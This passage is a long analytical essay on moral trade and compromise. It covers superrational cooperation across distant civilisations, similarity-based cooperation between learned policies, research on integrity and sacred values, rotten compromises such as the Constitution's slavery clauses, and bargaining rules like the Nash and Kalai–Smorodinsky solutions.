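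The requirement is easier to meet when there are more players. In the twenty-person game, sending C costs $5, and each extra C from someone else is worth $2. Sending C is therefore worthwhile if it raises the expected number of other Cs by 2.5, which is an increase of about 13 percentage points in the probability that each of the 19 other players sends C.

### From twenty letters to a very large universe

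Oesterheld applies this reasoning to agents throughout the universe, which is probably vast, perhaps infinite, and likely to contain many civilisations that can never affect one another. Some of their members will think about dilemmas like this one much as people on Earth do, but will want different things, since agents can share a way of making decisions without sharing any goals. Some will also care about what happens in distant places, including Earth.

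Suppose an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little of it left. She can do 1 unit of good by her own values, or she can help build a happy, inventive society worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. An agent in another civilisation cares mostly about interesting art. Her world is full of it, but it also has wars and suffering animals, which she could do something about without giving up much of what she values. Neither agent can contact or reward the other. But if they reason alike, the first agent's decision to help is evidence that the second will help too, and the first would gain far more from that than she gives up.

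With so many agents, cooperating can make sense even if each one's decision is only weakly correlated with ours. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents make decisions that have nothing to do with ours, but that this still leaves a billion who are each 1% more likely to cooperate if we do. If we cooperate, we should then expect 10 million more cooperators. He says that if those billion decisions are mostly independent of one another, some large number of extra cooperators is almost certain, so this isn't a wager on a tiny chance of a huge reward. But the 1% is a guess, and if it is wrong, it may be wrong for all billion agents at once.

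He also works out how far the cooperation should go. Suppose *n* agents always make the same decision, and each can either produce a benefit *x* for its own values or a benefit *y* for each of *k* agents picked at random. If they all help others, each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of being picked by any given helper, so it expects *n* × *k*/*n* × *y*, or *ky*. If they all help themselves, it gets *x*. When *k* is 1, an agent should therefore give its own values no priority and help a stranger's values whenever it can do even slightly more for them. This conclusion is much stronger than the claim that agents should do each other favours that take little from their own goals, and it requires perfect correlation, symmetrical positions and comparable utilities.

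### One sum for every participant

Oesterheld concludes that every participant should maximise the same compromise utility function, an impartially weighted sum of all the participants' utility functions. The form of the sum comes from Harsanyi's theorem. Agents who favour themselves miss opportunities, just as the ecologists and welfarists did by using different rates in their two regions. Suppose two participants each count their own utility double, and each can give the other 1.5 units of utility by giving up 1. Both refuse, because 2 × 1 is more than 1.5, although each would have gained 0.5 if both had accepted.

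Treutlein (2023) proves a general version of this in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If the effects of the participants' actions simply add up and each participant has a smoothly curved frontier, two participants who maximise differently weighted sums can't reach a Pareto-optimal result together.

A participant cannot expect to be the only one who doesn't cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who adopts the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The others have the same reasons to exempt themselves as Dennis does, so if he follows this rule, he should expect another player, Dana, to exempt Dana.

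The weights are harder to settle, because utility functions have no natural units. Oesterheld wants weights that give every participant the same expected gain, and he mentions variance normalisation as a promising approach. It rescales the utility functions so that each varies equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein objects that this can leave a participant worse off than no compromise at all, and gives an example with these payoffs:

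| | Player 2 acts selfishly | Player 2 does the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 acts selfishly** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **Player 1 helps player 2** | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

The two players' utilities have the same variance, so normalising them leaves the weights equal. The largest sum is then 2, in the bottom left cell, where player 1 loses 1 and gains nothing. Player 1 can't do better than 0 in any cell, so no deal could benefit player 1, but the normalised sum doesn't depend on the fallback. Treutlein prefers to choose a point on the frontier that improves on the fallback for everyone, such as the Nash bargaining solution, and then work out which weights lead to it.

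### Rules of thumb instead of a sum

Nobody could calculate such a sum before each decision. Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published Oesterheld's paper, proposes rules of thumb instead in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR stands for "multiverse-wide superrationality"). He says that a detailed model of everyone's values would be too unreliable and take too much effort to consult, so the rules only approximate it. One is to help other participants' values when one can do a lot for them with little sacrifice, and not to harm them for a small gain. He notes that this is good advice even for people who reject the whole argument about distant civilisations. The rule captures only some of the possible gains, but a more demanding one would be easier to get wrong.

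Gloor also worries that the participants are in different positions. Some values are more common than others, and some are easier for strangers to understand or serve. Participants also differ in their skills, their resources and how much they know about one another. If their decisions are supposed to be similar because their situations are, these differences might mean that their decisions aren't linked.

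He answers that the agents can still face the same problem at a more general level, where they choose a procedure for deciding what to do. The same procedure can lead different agents to different actions. For instance, four groups with different values might all work on a project that each likes fairly well, while four others work on another. An agent well placed to help some neglected group might do that instead. All of them could be following the same rule, which is to do whatever would produce the largest gains for everyone if all participants chose that way.

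Such a rule is easy to misapply. Suppose a popular project does 1 unit of good for each of nine value systems and none for a tenth, which is hard to help. Occasionally, someone has a chance to do 20 units of good for the tenth. With equal weights, they should take it, because the popular project does only 9 units in total. But if everyone habitually treats the popular project as the cooperative choice, they will miss these rare chances, and the tenth value system will gain nothing from the compromise.

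People may also fool themselves about which rule they are following, which Gloor calls "superrationalizing". He imagines Straightforwardists, whose priorities most other participants share, and Complicatedists, whose priorities few others share. The Straightforwardists are happy with rough reasoning because it tends to favour popular projects. They assume that everyone else will reason roughly too, but the Complicatedists don't have that motive. The Complicatedists may take extra care not to harm minorities and expect the same care from everyone, but they are careful only because they are a minority. In both cases, the others don't share the group's real reason for choosing its rule, so the group can infer little about their choices from its own.

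### Is one's own choice really evidence?

A causal decision theorist would reject this reasoning, since nothing Rebecca does can change what a distant agent does. Philosophers often test the disagreement on Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave behind a smaller, visible sum. Oesterheld cites a survey of philosophers by Bourget and Chalmers (2014), in which about 30% would take both the box and the visible sum, as causal theorists advise, and about 20% would take only the box. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

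Evidential reasoning seems to give silly advice in medical cases, which is one reason to side with the causal theorists. Suppose 90% of people who chew gum die young of throat abscesses, compared with 10% of people who don't. Suppose also that a gene causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum, and that chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die this way, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. People should clearly chew gum, but someone who treats chewing as bad news about their genes might refuse to.

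Oesterheld replies that this correlation comes from a gene that influences people's choices, while the superrational one comes from two agents working through the same reasoning. Under some decision theories, this difference makes it rational both to chew gum and to cooperate with one's copies. He adds that even an evidential theorist can chew gum if the gene works by causing a craving, because a decision reached by studying the mortality figures is then poor evidence about whether someone has the gene. This defends superrationality against the example, but a causal theorist can accept that the two correlations differ and still deny that either is a reason to act.

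Causal theorists accept part of the conclusion. If Rebecca learns that someone will copy her tonight and make her play against the copies tomorrow, she has a causal reason to commit herself to cooperating now, because the copies will inherit the commitment. This reason doesn't apply to distant agents who already exist. Treutlein also mentions that even someone who thinks evidential decision theory is probably wrong might have a reason to act on it, since so much may depend on the decisions of so many agents.

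### Similar reasoning and different values

Some people may also suspect that their decisions correlate only with those of near copies of themselves, who would mostly share their values and so have little to trade. Oesterheld doubts that the correlation is so limited, because agents with almost any goal can use the same method of making decisions. But the agents must also apply that method in the same way, even when their circumstances and the conclusions they want differ.

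In Treutlein's model, each participant has a type, which consists of its values and its situation, and beliefs about how common the other types are. When there are many participants, an agent's own actions make up a negligible part of the total effect on its values. It gains from compromise if the help it expects from other types outweighs what it loses because other agents of its own type are compromising too.

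The number of participants therefore matters. In one of Treutlein's examples, an agent can produce 3 for its own values, or 2 for its own and 2 for a second set of values. Each other agent has an even chance of sharing its values. With one other agent, it expects a total of 4.5 for its own values if everyone acts selfishly and 4 if everyone compromises. With ten others, it expects 18 if everyone acts selfishly and 22 if everyone compromises.

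Treutlein also considers two equally common types that each tend to think their own type is more common. Each type can spend its resources on either set of values, with diminishing returns, and they agree on the Nash bargaining solution. Treutlein's formulas give these gains, as a percentage of what each type would expect without compromise. The last column assumes a billion units of resources.

| Believed chance that another agent has the other type's values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
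|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, the gains from trade shrink much faster than an agent's estimate of how common the other type is. An agent that thinks the other type is rare expects fewer agents to help it. It also expects less help from each of them, because they think its own type is rare. With logarithmic returns, the first resources spent on any set of values matter so much that trade remains worthwhile at lower estimates.

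Doubting the correlation has the same effect as believing that the other type is rare. Suppose the two types are equally common, but an agent thinks its decision correlates with everyone who shares its values and with only half of those who don't. If both types think this way, the gain with square-root returns falls from 41% to about 12%. So the objection that similar reasoning tends to go with similar values may not rule out superrational compromise, but it makes the gain much smaller.

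### Unknown values and uncertain membership

Agents who will never meet also have to guess what the others want. Oesterheld thinks that studying how biological evolution and culture shape values gives at least weak evidence about this. If an agent is very unsure what a value system favours, that system will have little influence on its decisions, however much weight the agent gives it. The agent also can't do anything for agents who don't care what happens in its part of the universe.

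Partly for these reasons, his practical advice is quite general. He recommends encouraging ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also recommends making sure that our descendants take up superrational cooperation, since they should be better at working out what distant agents want. People could support most of this advice for other reasons, so the fact that it is sensible is only weak evidence for the argument.

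The sum also depends on whose values it includes. Suppose 60 participants want happiness and 40 want knowledge, all with equal weights, and a unit of resources can produce one unit of either. Maximising the sum then means producing happiness. If half of the happiness group turn out not to reason superrationally, only 30 remain, and maximising the sum means producing knowledge, even though nobody's values have changed. Someone who can't tell which distant agents reason as they do therefore can't tell which sum they ought to maximise.

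Some participants may also do better by leaving others out. Suppose Ann and Bob can each give the other 3 at a cost of 1, but each time one of them does so, Carla loses 2. Without cooperation, all three get 0. If Ann and Bob cooperate, they get 2 each and Carla gets −4. Carla has nothing to offer them, so she avoids a loss only if they don't cooperate, and they would both do better by leaving any such arrangement and cooperating with each other. Treutlein shows that in cases like this, no compromise can be stable and also leave everyone at least as well off as if they had all acted selfishly. This is a serious problem for a theory on which everyone is supposed to gain.

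Even participants who agree on the membership have many compromises to choose from. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's action is the best one given the evidence it gives about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma can both be dependency equilibria, as can any arrangement that leaves everyone at least as well off as selfish play. Treutlein suggests that agents might settle on the Nash bargaining solution without communicating, because it follows from a few simple principles that others are likely to discover too. But each agent is trying to predict the others' decisions, which depend on their predictions of its own decision. Max Daniel, who commented on an earlier draft, said this was connected to some of his reasons for doubting that the idea has practical implications for humans.

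### Agents that can see how similar they are

Two agents that can observe how similar they are may be able to cooperate without relying on evidential decision theory. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse et al., 2022) studies a game in which two people each submit a policy, such as a neural network, to play a one-off prisoner's dilemma for them. In earlier work, each program could read the other's source code. Here, each policy sees only one number, a noisy measure of how different the two policies are.

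In the simplest version, each policy is a threshold, and it cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, the gap is 0.25, so the first policy cooperates a quarter of the time and the second half the time.

If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers theirs to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so their policy cooperates 80% of the time and the other policy 90%. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a player who cooperates gives up *c* = 1, and the other player gains *b* = 3. The player who lowered their threshold gains 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 by cooperating less but loses 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 because the other policy also cooperates less, so they end up worse off. Raising the threshold would also leave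 them worse off, since it only makes the other policy cooperate less. Mutual cooperation is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

A causal decision theorist can accept this result, because the choice of policy affects the number the other policy receives. But the result requires *b* to be at least twice *c*, and Rebecca's *b* is only about 1.9 times her *c*. If she lowered her threshold to 0.9, she would save 0.14 and lose 0.13. A different pattern of random error might suit her better. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, for example when both thresholds are 0 or below.

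Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with the right measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee themselves, including some very lopsided deals. But they also prove that both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on, provided the game is symmetrical, each player's contribution is separate and the measure meets a few plausible conditions.

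They then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, using a harder prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are complicated functions that a network has to approximate. Each player gets −1 for full mutual cooperation and −5 for full mutual defection. The two networks took turns learning to maximise their own payoffs against each other. They failed to cooperate in all 26 runs that began with random networks, and their average payoff was about −5.3. In another 28 runs, each network first trained against copies of itself and against randomly generated opponents. The networks reached partial cooperation in 26 of these, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.8. The two players' payoffs usually ended up almost equal.

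The practice made the networks cooperate almost fully, but they cooperated somewhat less once they started training against each other. Learning to tell a copy from a random network may also prepare a network poorly for a skilled opponent that resembles a cooperator but defects, so networks trained this way might cooperate with policies that are too different from their own.

The experimenters also gave the networks a measure of their similarity. Agents outside the experiment would need a source they could trust, such as a mediator or proof that the same code produced them both. If their values conflict, they must also decide what counts as acting alike, as homo moralis must.

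## The case against compromising on moral principle

Every route to compromise described so far lets an agent weigh a loss by its own values against a larger gain. Many people deny that violating a moral principle can be weighed this way. They believe some acts are wrong whatever one gets in return, and that a person who asks what would make such an act worthwhile has misunderstood why it is wrong.

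### Acts that no gain can offset

Suppose Paul offers to give up meat for good if Victoria eats one steak a year at his birthday dinner. If all she wants is less animal suffering, this is a better deal than giving away 1% of her income, since one steak does very little harm compared with hundreds of meals. But if she believes it is wrong for her to eat animals, she will refuse. Telling her that *b* is hundreds of times larger than *c* won't change her mind, because she sees eating the steak as something she must not do rather than as a harm to weigh against the benefit.

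In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams defended people who refuse to compromise on their principles. His example is George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. Someone offers him a job researching them, and a more zealous chemist will take it if he declines. The research would therefore go more slowly if George accepted. Williams thought this didn't settle the matter, because each person is specially responsible for their own actions. If George has to set aside his deepest convictions whenever doing so would produce better consequences, he loses what Williams called his integrity.

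Ord accepts that people with side constraints, which are rules about what they themselves may not do, can't agree to break those rules as part of a trade. But none of his examples requires anyone to do that. Victoria gives money to fight poverty and Rebecca gives to Oxfam, and neither thinks her donation is wrong. So integrity rules out particular terms of a trade, such as the steak. It would rule out Rebecca's deal with Christopher only if she believed she had a strict duty to spend that $1,000 on gun rights.

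A side constraint can still make a trade less attractive. If Victoria thinks her own diet matters much more than other people's, she gains less from changing Paul's. Ord still expects her to see some value in changing it, since anyone who thinks it wrong to make animals suffer presumably minds when others do it. She might also object that Paul is giving up meat for the wrong reason. Ord replies that societies deter murder with the threat of jail, and few people think a murder prevented this way is as bad as one committed.

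Räikkä (2025), in *When Is It Hard to Compromise?*, cites another reply, by Katrien Devolder and Thomas Douglas. They argue that if a compromise serves one of a person's core values, such as a commitment to seeking public agreement, it isn't clear why giving up another core value for it should make them lose their integrity. This reply helps people torn between two ideals more than it helps Victoria, who still thinks she mustn't eat the steak even though eating it would also serve something she cares about deeply.

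### Why strict principles can help a trade

Strict principles have an advantage once a deal is under way. Suppose Christopher has already given his $1,000 to Oxfam, and Rebecca could secretly send hers to the gun rights campaign. By her values, that would make the world better by 0.7. Ord notes that if nobody can enforce the deal and her reputation is safe, most forms of consequentialism imply that she would be wrong to keep her word. Consequentialists therefore depend more than others on enforcement and reputation.

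If Rebecca instead believes that lying and breaking promises are always wrong, she will pay, and Christopher can safely go first if he knows this about her. She already has the kind of disposition that Gauthier wanted people to acquire, though her reasons for having it have nothing to do with benefit. Her strictness leads her to refuse some terms, but it also makes her a better partner once she has agreed to a deal.

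Some constraints may even encourage trade. Ord mentions someone who thinks they may not lie to prevent suffering but may persuade another person to tell the same lie. Such a person could have a reason to trade for an act they would never perform, although many people would call this hypocrisy.

Virtue ethicists could object to moral trade because they judge conduct by the character it expresses, and Paul doesn't become compassionate by agreeing to a bargain about meat. Ord's answer comes from Aristotle, who held that people become just by doing just things, even if they begin for the wrong reasons. After some years of eating as a compassionate person would, Paul may start to care about animals. But habit could also weaken the values of the person who concedes. If Rebecca leaves gun rights undefended year after year, she may come to care about them less. By her present values that would be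 a loss, and she should consider it before she agrees.

### When both sides believe they are right

People also hold their moral judgements to be true, which seems to make them harder to compromise on than tastes. If one friend wants Korean food and the other wants Italian, they can have a main course at one restaurant and dessert at the other, and neither has to think the other is mistaken. Räikkä contrasts this with a dispute over euthanasia, saying that someone who opposes it but thinks it perfectly fine for others to disagree is either unsure of her view or doesn't much care whether it is true. Theodore Benditt, whom Räikkä quotes, concluded that in such disputes neither side will think the other has a legitimate claim that it ought to partly satisfy.

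Søren Holm went further in a 2010 article on euthanasia. Räikkä reports that Holm considered compromise unviable when deep values conflict over an important ethical issue. Agreeing to disagree would require supporters of euthanasia to tolerate a ban they consider illiberal, and opponents to accept a kind of killing they consider profoundly unethical. Holm thought philosophers on either side could hardly do this comfortably while still believing their own argument was correct.

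Meeting halfway can also produce something that both sides think is worse than either original proposal. In one of Räikkä's examples, two doctors disagree about whether to give a heart patient treatment A or treatment B. Two other treatments lie between them, but both doctors know that these are much riskier than A or B. They would do better if one of them gave way, perhaps in return for having the final say next time. This is a good reason to distrust the midpoint between two positions, but not to distrust compromise in general. Taking turns is also a compromise, and so was the coin toss that let Nadia and Joel work together on one project.

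Räikkä replies to Holm that nothing in the nature of principles makes them harder to compromise on than interests, and that whether people find it harder is an empirical question. Strong feelings and stubbornness occur in both kinds of dispute. A woman who loves her old house may find it unbearable to sell it for less than she wants. Another may refuse to miss church on Sundays without thinking that everyone should go. People usually compromise because they expect to gain on balance, and a concession on one moral question can achieve a great deal on another. Confidence in one's views doesn't have to prevent compromise either, since people who are good at compromising seldom change their minds.

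This refutes the claim that compromise over deep values is impossible, but it doesn't show that such compromises are common. Räikkä doubts that much research compares the two kinds.

### Does disagreement itself give a reason to compromise?

In *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy* (2005), the philosopher Simon May argued that the only good reasons for moral compromise in politics are pragmatic. An opponent of abortion might support a mild restriction because a stricter bill would fail, and so get as much as she can of what she thinks is right. A principled reason would have to come from the disagreement itself, and May thought it provided none. If her opponents' arguments suggest that she is wrong, she should correct her view, which isn't a compromise. If they don't, he saw no principled reason for her to move towards a position she believes is mistaken.

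Daniel Weinstock replied that a concession can express respect for people whose judgement one has reason to think is as good as one's own, and that it can help sustain a democratic community. Klemens Kappel argued that disagreement can change which policy is best, all things considered. In *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, Margalit (2006) says the Talmud recognises three reasons to compromise for the sake of peace: to neutralise hostility, to reduce friction, and to acknowledge that a rival's claim has force, even if one could win the case in court.

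The arguments from exchange require only pragmatic reasons to compromise, since each side expects to get more of what it already values. But a pragmatic reason can disappear when one side becomes strong enough to win outright, which is why John Rawls distinguished a modus vivendi from an agreement that people support for moral reasons. Someone who concedes out of respect still has a reason to keep the agreement when they no longer need it. May's critics have to explain how much respect requires, because a campaigner might show respect by listening to her opponents and accepting the result of a vote, without changing what she votes for.

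### What happens when someone offers money

Psychologists have studied how people respond when asked to give up a principle for a price. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as too important to compare with ordinary goods. They call exchanging a sacred value for money or another everyday good a taboo trade-off, and exchanging one sacred value for another a tragic trade-off.

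In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In some versions, he had to choose between saving Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a $1 million liver transplant, and spending the money on other hospital needs. In others, only one liver was available, and he had to choose between Johnny and a six-year-old boy. Robert decided either quickly or after long thought. The table shows the participants' average moral outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

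| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| A child's life or $1 million | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child's life or another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People thought better of Robert when he agonised over a choice between two lives, but worse of him when he agonised over a choice between a life and a sum of money. Even when he chose the life over the money, outrage was 1.51 if he decided at once and about 3.4 if he deliberated for a long time. Tetlock and colleagues explain this by saying that people break some commitments just by weighing them against something else. For example, a parent who seriously works out what a child is worth in dollars has failed as a parent, whatever the answer.

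Just reading about such exchanges can also make people more resistant to them. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists how willing they were to campaign against a law allowing people to buy and sell adoption rights. Liberals averaged 4.35 out of 7 if they answered before judging a list of taboo trade-offs, and 5.68 if they answered afterwards. For conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. Libertarians, who had little objection to the taboo trade-offs, averaged about 2.1 either way. So groups can differ in which values they treat as sacred.

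These students were reacting to imaginary cases in which they had nothing at stake. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, put more realistic choices to people living through a conflict. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed compromise on the issues in question. In addition, 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees were what Ginges and colleagues call moral absolutists, who rejected any trade-off on the issue, however great the benefit to their people.

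Three of the six hypothetical peace deals were versions of the same deal, and each participant saw one of the three, chosen at random. The basic version required a painful concession in return for a two-state solution. Another added a material benefit, and another added a concession by the other side on something sacred to it.

| Who was asked | Basic deal | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
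|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

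When the deal included a material benefit, participants who weren't absolutists showed less anger and less support for violence, as a bargaining model would predict, while absolutists showed more of both. In some versions the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity rather than cash, so the absolutists weren't reacting only to being offered money.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about 48% among the students, the odds of intense support for a violent response by 75% among the settlers, and the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack by about 48% among the refugees. The absolutists seemed to soften for some reason other than confidence that the deal would work, which the concessions did not noticeably raise.

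Ginges and colleagues also quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy of 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt Hamas had recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

The experiments measured what people said about hypothetical deals, not what they would do if a government signed one. Some of the questions about violence also asked people to predict how others in their own group would react. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the models in earlier sections, where adding something a person values can only make a deal more attractive. A utility function for these absolutists would have to include the outcome, how they get it, and what kind of people they would become by accepting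 it.

Sacred values don't necessarily rule out compromise. Tomasik interprets the research as showing that people who won't trade a sacred value for money may still trade it for another sacred value, so a deal may need to include more than one kind of good. According to Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. Negotiators can use this framing to reach agreement, but they can also use it to disguise a deal that people would be right to reject.

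Absolutists are only part of the population. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to evaluate 256 possible peace deals, and found 55 that both groups valued more than the status quo. The deals that both favoured most included freedom of movement, access to holy sites for everyone, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. A deal that suits both populations overall could still enrage the absolutists in each, who may be the most willing to fight it.

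### Agreements at someone else's expense

Finding the right unit for trading values does not make an agreement just. Margalit (2009), in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, calls a political compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat humans as humans. He thinks morality rests on treating people as fellow humans, so an agreement to uphold such a regime attacks morality itself. He regards most political compromises as good and accepts even shabby ones for the sake of peace, but holds that people must avoid rotten ones "come what may".

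His test case is the United States Constitution. To form the Union, its framers allowed slavery to continue, let slaves be imported until 1808, and required states to return people who had escaped slavery in other states. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison called the agreement "a covenant with death". James Madison admitted that twenty more years of imports would do great harm, but defended the clause because the trade could have continued forever under the existing arrangement.

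Madison was comparing the agreement with the fallback, as any bargainer would. Margalit thinks this isn't enough. In his lectures he grants that the framers might have believed in good faith that the Union would help to end slavery, and he thinks the Union probably did weaken it. But he holds that the victims can be made to wait at most one generation, because nobody may sacrifice the lives of people living now for the benefit of those who come later. The 1808 date came close to that limit, but the promise was only to end imports. If the framers had agreed to abolish slavery itself by then, he says, there would have been a very strong case for the Union. Instead they recognized slavery, which he compares to a cockroach that ruins a whole bowl of soup.

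The rule is less absolute than it sounds. In the lectures, Margalit calls "come what may" an overstatement and allows a rotten compromise if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. That exception requires some of the weighing that the rule was meant to exclude, although the only gain that counts is preventing such harm. It also isn't always clear which regimes the rule covers. A reviewer in Commonweal notes that Margalit finds compromise with Stalin's regime more acceptable than compromise with Hitler's, because Stalin's, for all its cruelty, did not deny that its victims were human.

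Margalit observes that most rotten compromises are made at the expense of a third party. The replies about integrity and sacred values do not answer this objection. When two sides compare a deal with their fallback, each counts only what it cares about. An outsider may have some protection if one side cares about them, as the welfarists care about the animals in Tomasik's example. Enslaved people had no such protection from framers who cared more about the Union.

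Ord argues that if there is a correct moral view, people's views are likely to cluster near it, so trades that improve the world by the parties' own views will probably improve it by the correct one too. This offers little protection to people whom a whole society has wrongly agreed to disregard, or whose defenders have no part in the negotiations. Madison also overlooked some of those affected when he compared the agreement with the fallback. For a person who had escaped from slavery to a free state, an agreement that obliged the state to send them back could be worse than no agreement, however much both sides gained from it.

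## How much weight should each side's values get?

Two sides willing to compromise can usually find many deals that both prefer to fighting, but they disagree about which to choose. One answer is that the stronger side should get more, because it would do better without a deal. Another is that everyone's values should count equally, however little power their supporters have. Economists have mostly looked for a rule that divides the gains fairly, given what each side could get without a deal.

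Tomasik accepts weighting each side's values by its power, though he recognises that people may not like this. Someone's own utility function can count every organism equally, but a side that expects to get most of what it wants by fighting won't settle for half. By power he means the chance of winning, which depends on a side's resources and how much it could still grow. A small movement that expects to grow should therefore hold out for more than its present size would get it. He compares this to a startup deciding whether to sell. Holding out can also go wrong, as when Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and had a market value below that two years later.

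Tomasik imagines a farmer, Joe, who thinks African Americans should be slaves and doesn't want anyone to persuade him otherwise. If every view had equal weight, Joe's would count for as much as the view that slavery is wrong. If power sets the weights, Tomasik says, the compromise will be over 99% against slavery. But the same principle would have favoured slaveholders when they were strong, so it gives a decent result here only because Joe's side now has little power. Giving each person equal weight, instead of each view, would also leave Joe with little influence, but it requires a way to compare what different people stand to gain or lose.

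### The 80–20 case

In Tomasik's example, the deep ecologists have an 80% chance of defeating the animal welfarists, so fighting is worth 80 to the ecologists and 20 to the welfarists. The frontier is the same as before, *E* = 100 − *A*²/100, where *A* is the welfarists' utility and *E* is the ecologists'. Both sides gain from any agreement on the frontier that gives the welfarists between 20 and 44.7, which leaves the ecologists with between 96 and 80.

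Power sets these limits but doesn't determine where between them the two sides should settle. Once one side has fixed its demand, the other does best by demanding exactly what remains, since demanding less would be pointless and demanding more would ruin the deal. As Tomasik points out, every division in the range is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose they try to settle the matter by maximising a weighted sum, with weight *w* on the welfarists' utility and 1 − *w* on the ecologists'. Another point for the welfarists costs the ecologists about *A*/50 points, so the sum stops rising when *w* = (1 − *w*)*A*/50, or

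*A* = 50*w*/(1 − *w*)

If the weights match each side's chance of winning, the welfarists' weight, *w*, is 0.2. They get 12.5 and would refuse, since they expect 20 from fighting. If the weights are equal, the welfarists get 50 and the ecologists get 75. The ecologists would then refuse, since they expect 80 from fighting. Both sides would accept only if *w* is between about 0.29 and 0.47.

The three best-known bargaining rules avoid this problem because they start from the fallback and divide what the sides gain beyond it. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. The equal-gains, or egalitarian, solution gives both sides the same gain in points.

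| Rule | Welfarists | Ecologists | Their gains | Weights that lead to the same point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 33.3 | 88.9 | 13.3 and 8.9 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 33.5 | 88.8 | 13.5 and 8.8 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| Equal gains | 30.6 | 90.6 | 10.6 and 10.6 | 0.38 and 0.62 |

At the Nash solution, a small shift in the welfarists' favour would raise their gain by the same percentage as it would reduce the ecologists' gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side about 55% of the most it could gain, which is 24.7 for the welfarists and 16 for the ecologists.

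The ecologists end up far ahead under all three rules because they start far ahead. But no rule gives them four fifths of the gains or four times the weight, and two of the three give the weaker side the larger gain. So Tomasik is right that power affects any deal the parties will accept, but that doesn't mean the weights should be proportional to power.

These rules also take the fallback as given, even if it is unjust. Räikkä (2024), in *Compromises and Fairness*, distinguishes the fairness of the bargaining position from the fairness of the result. If the weak party badly needs an agreement, a strong party can make offers that are really demands. If the ecologists' 80% chance came from stolen money, an equal division of the gains would still let them keep the advantage that the money bought.

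### What each rule assumes

The rules differ in which principles they respect. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they get the same.
- Changing the units or zero point of either side's utility function makes no difference to the outcome.
- If the chosen deal is still available, removing other deals doesn't change the choice. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

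The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates the fourth condition. Suppose a new law forbids any agreement that gives the welfarists more than 40. Nobody was going to choose one, so the Nash solution stays at 33.3. But the welfarists' largest possible gain falls from 24.7 to 20, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives them 32.1 instead of 33.5. This may seem reasonable to someone who thinks a side's concession should depend on the most it could have gained.

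Oddly, the Nash solution can leave one side worse off when the available options improve. Suppose two sides have fallbacks of 0 and can choose 100 for either side and nothing for the other, 75 for each, or any lottery between these. The Nash solution is 75 each. If a new option gives the first side 100 and the second side 70, the product of the gains rises from 5,625 to 7,000, so the Nash solution switches to that option and the second side loses 5. The other two rules use a lottery that gives each side about 77. The equal-gains rule never makes a side worse off when the options improve, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can if the new options raise the most that the other side could gain.

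A weighted sum has Harsanyi's theorem behind it but, as the 80–20 case shows, ignores the fallback.

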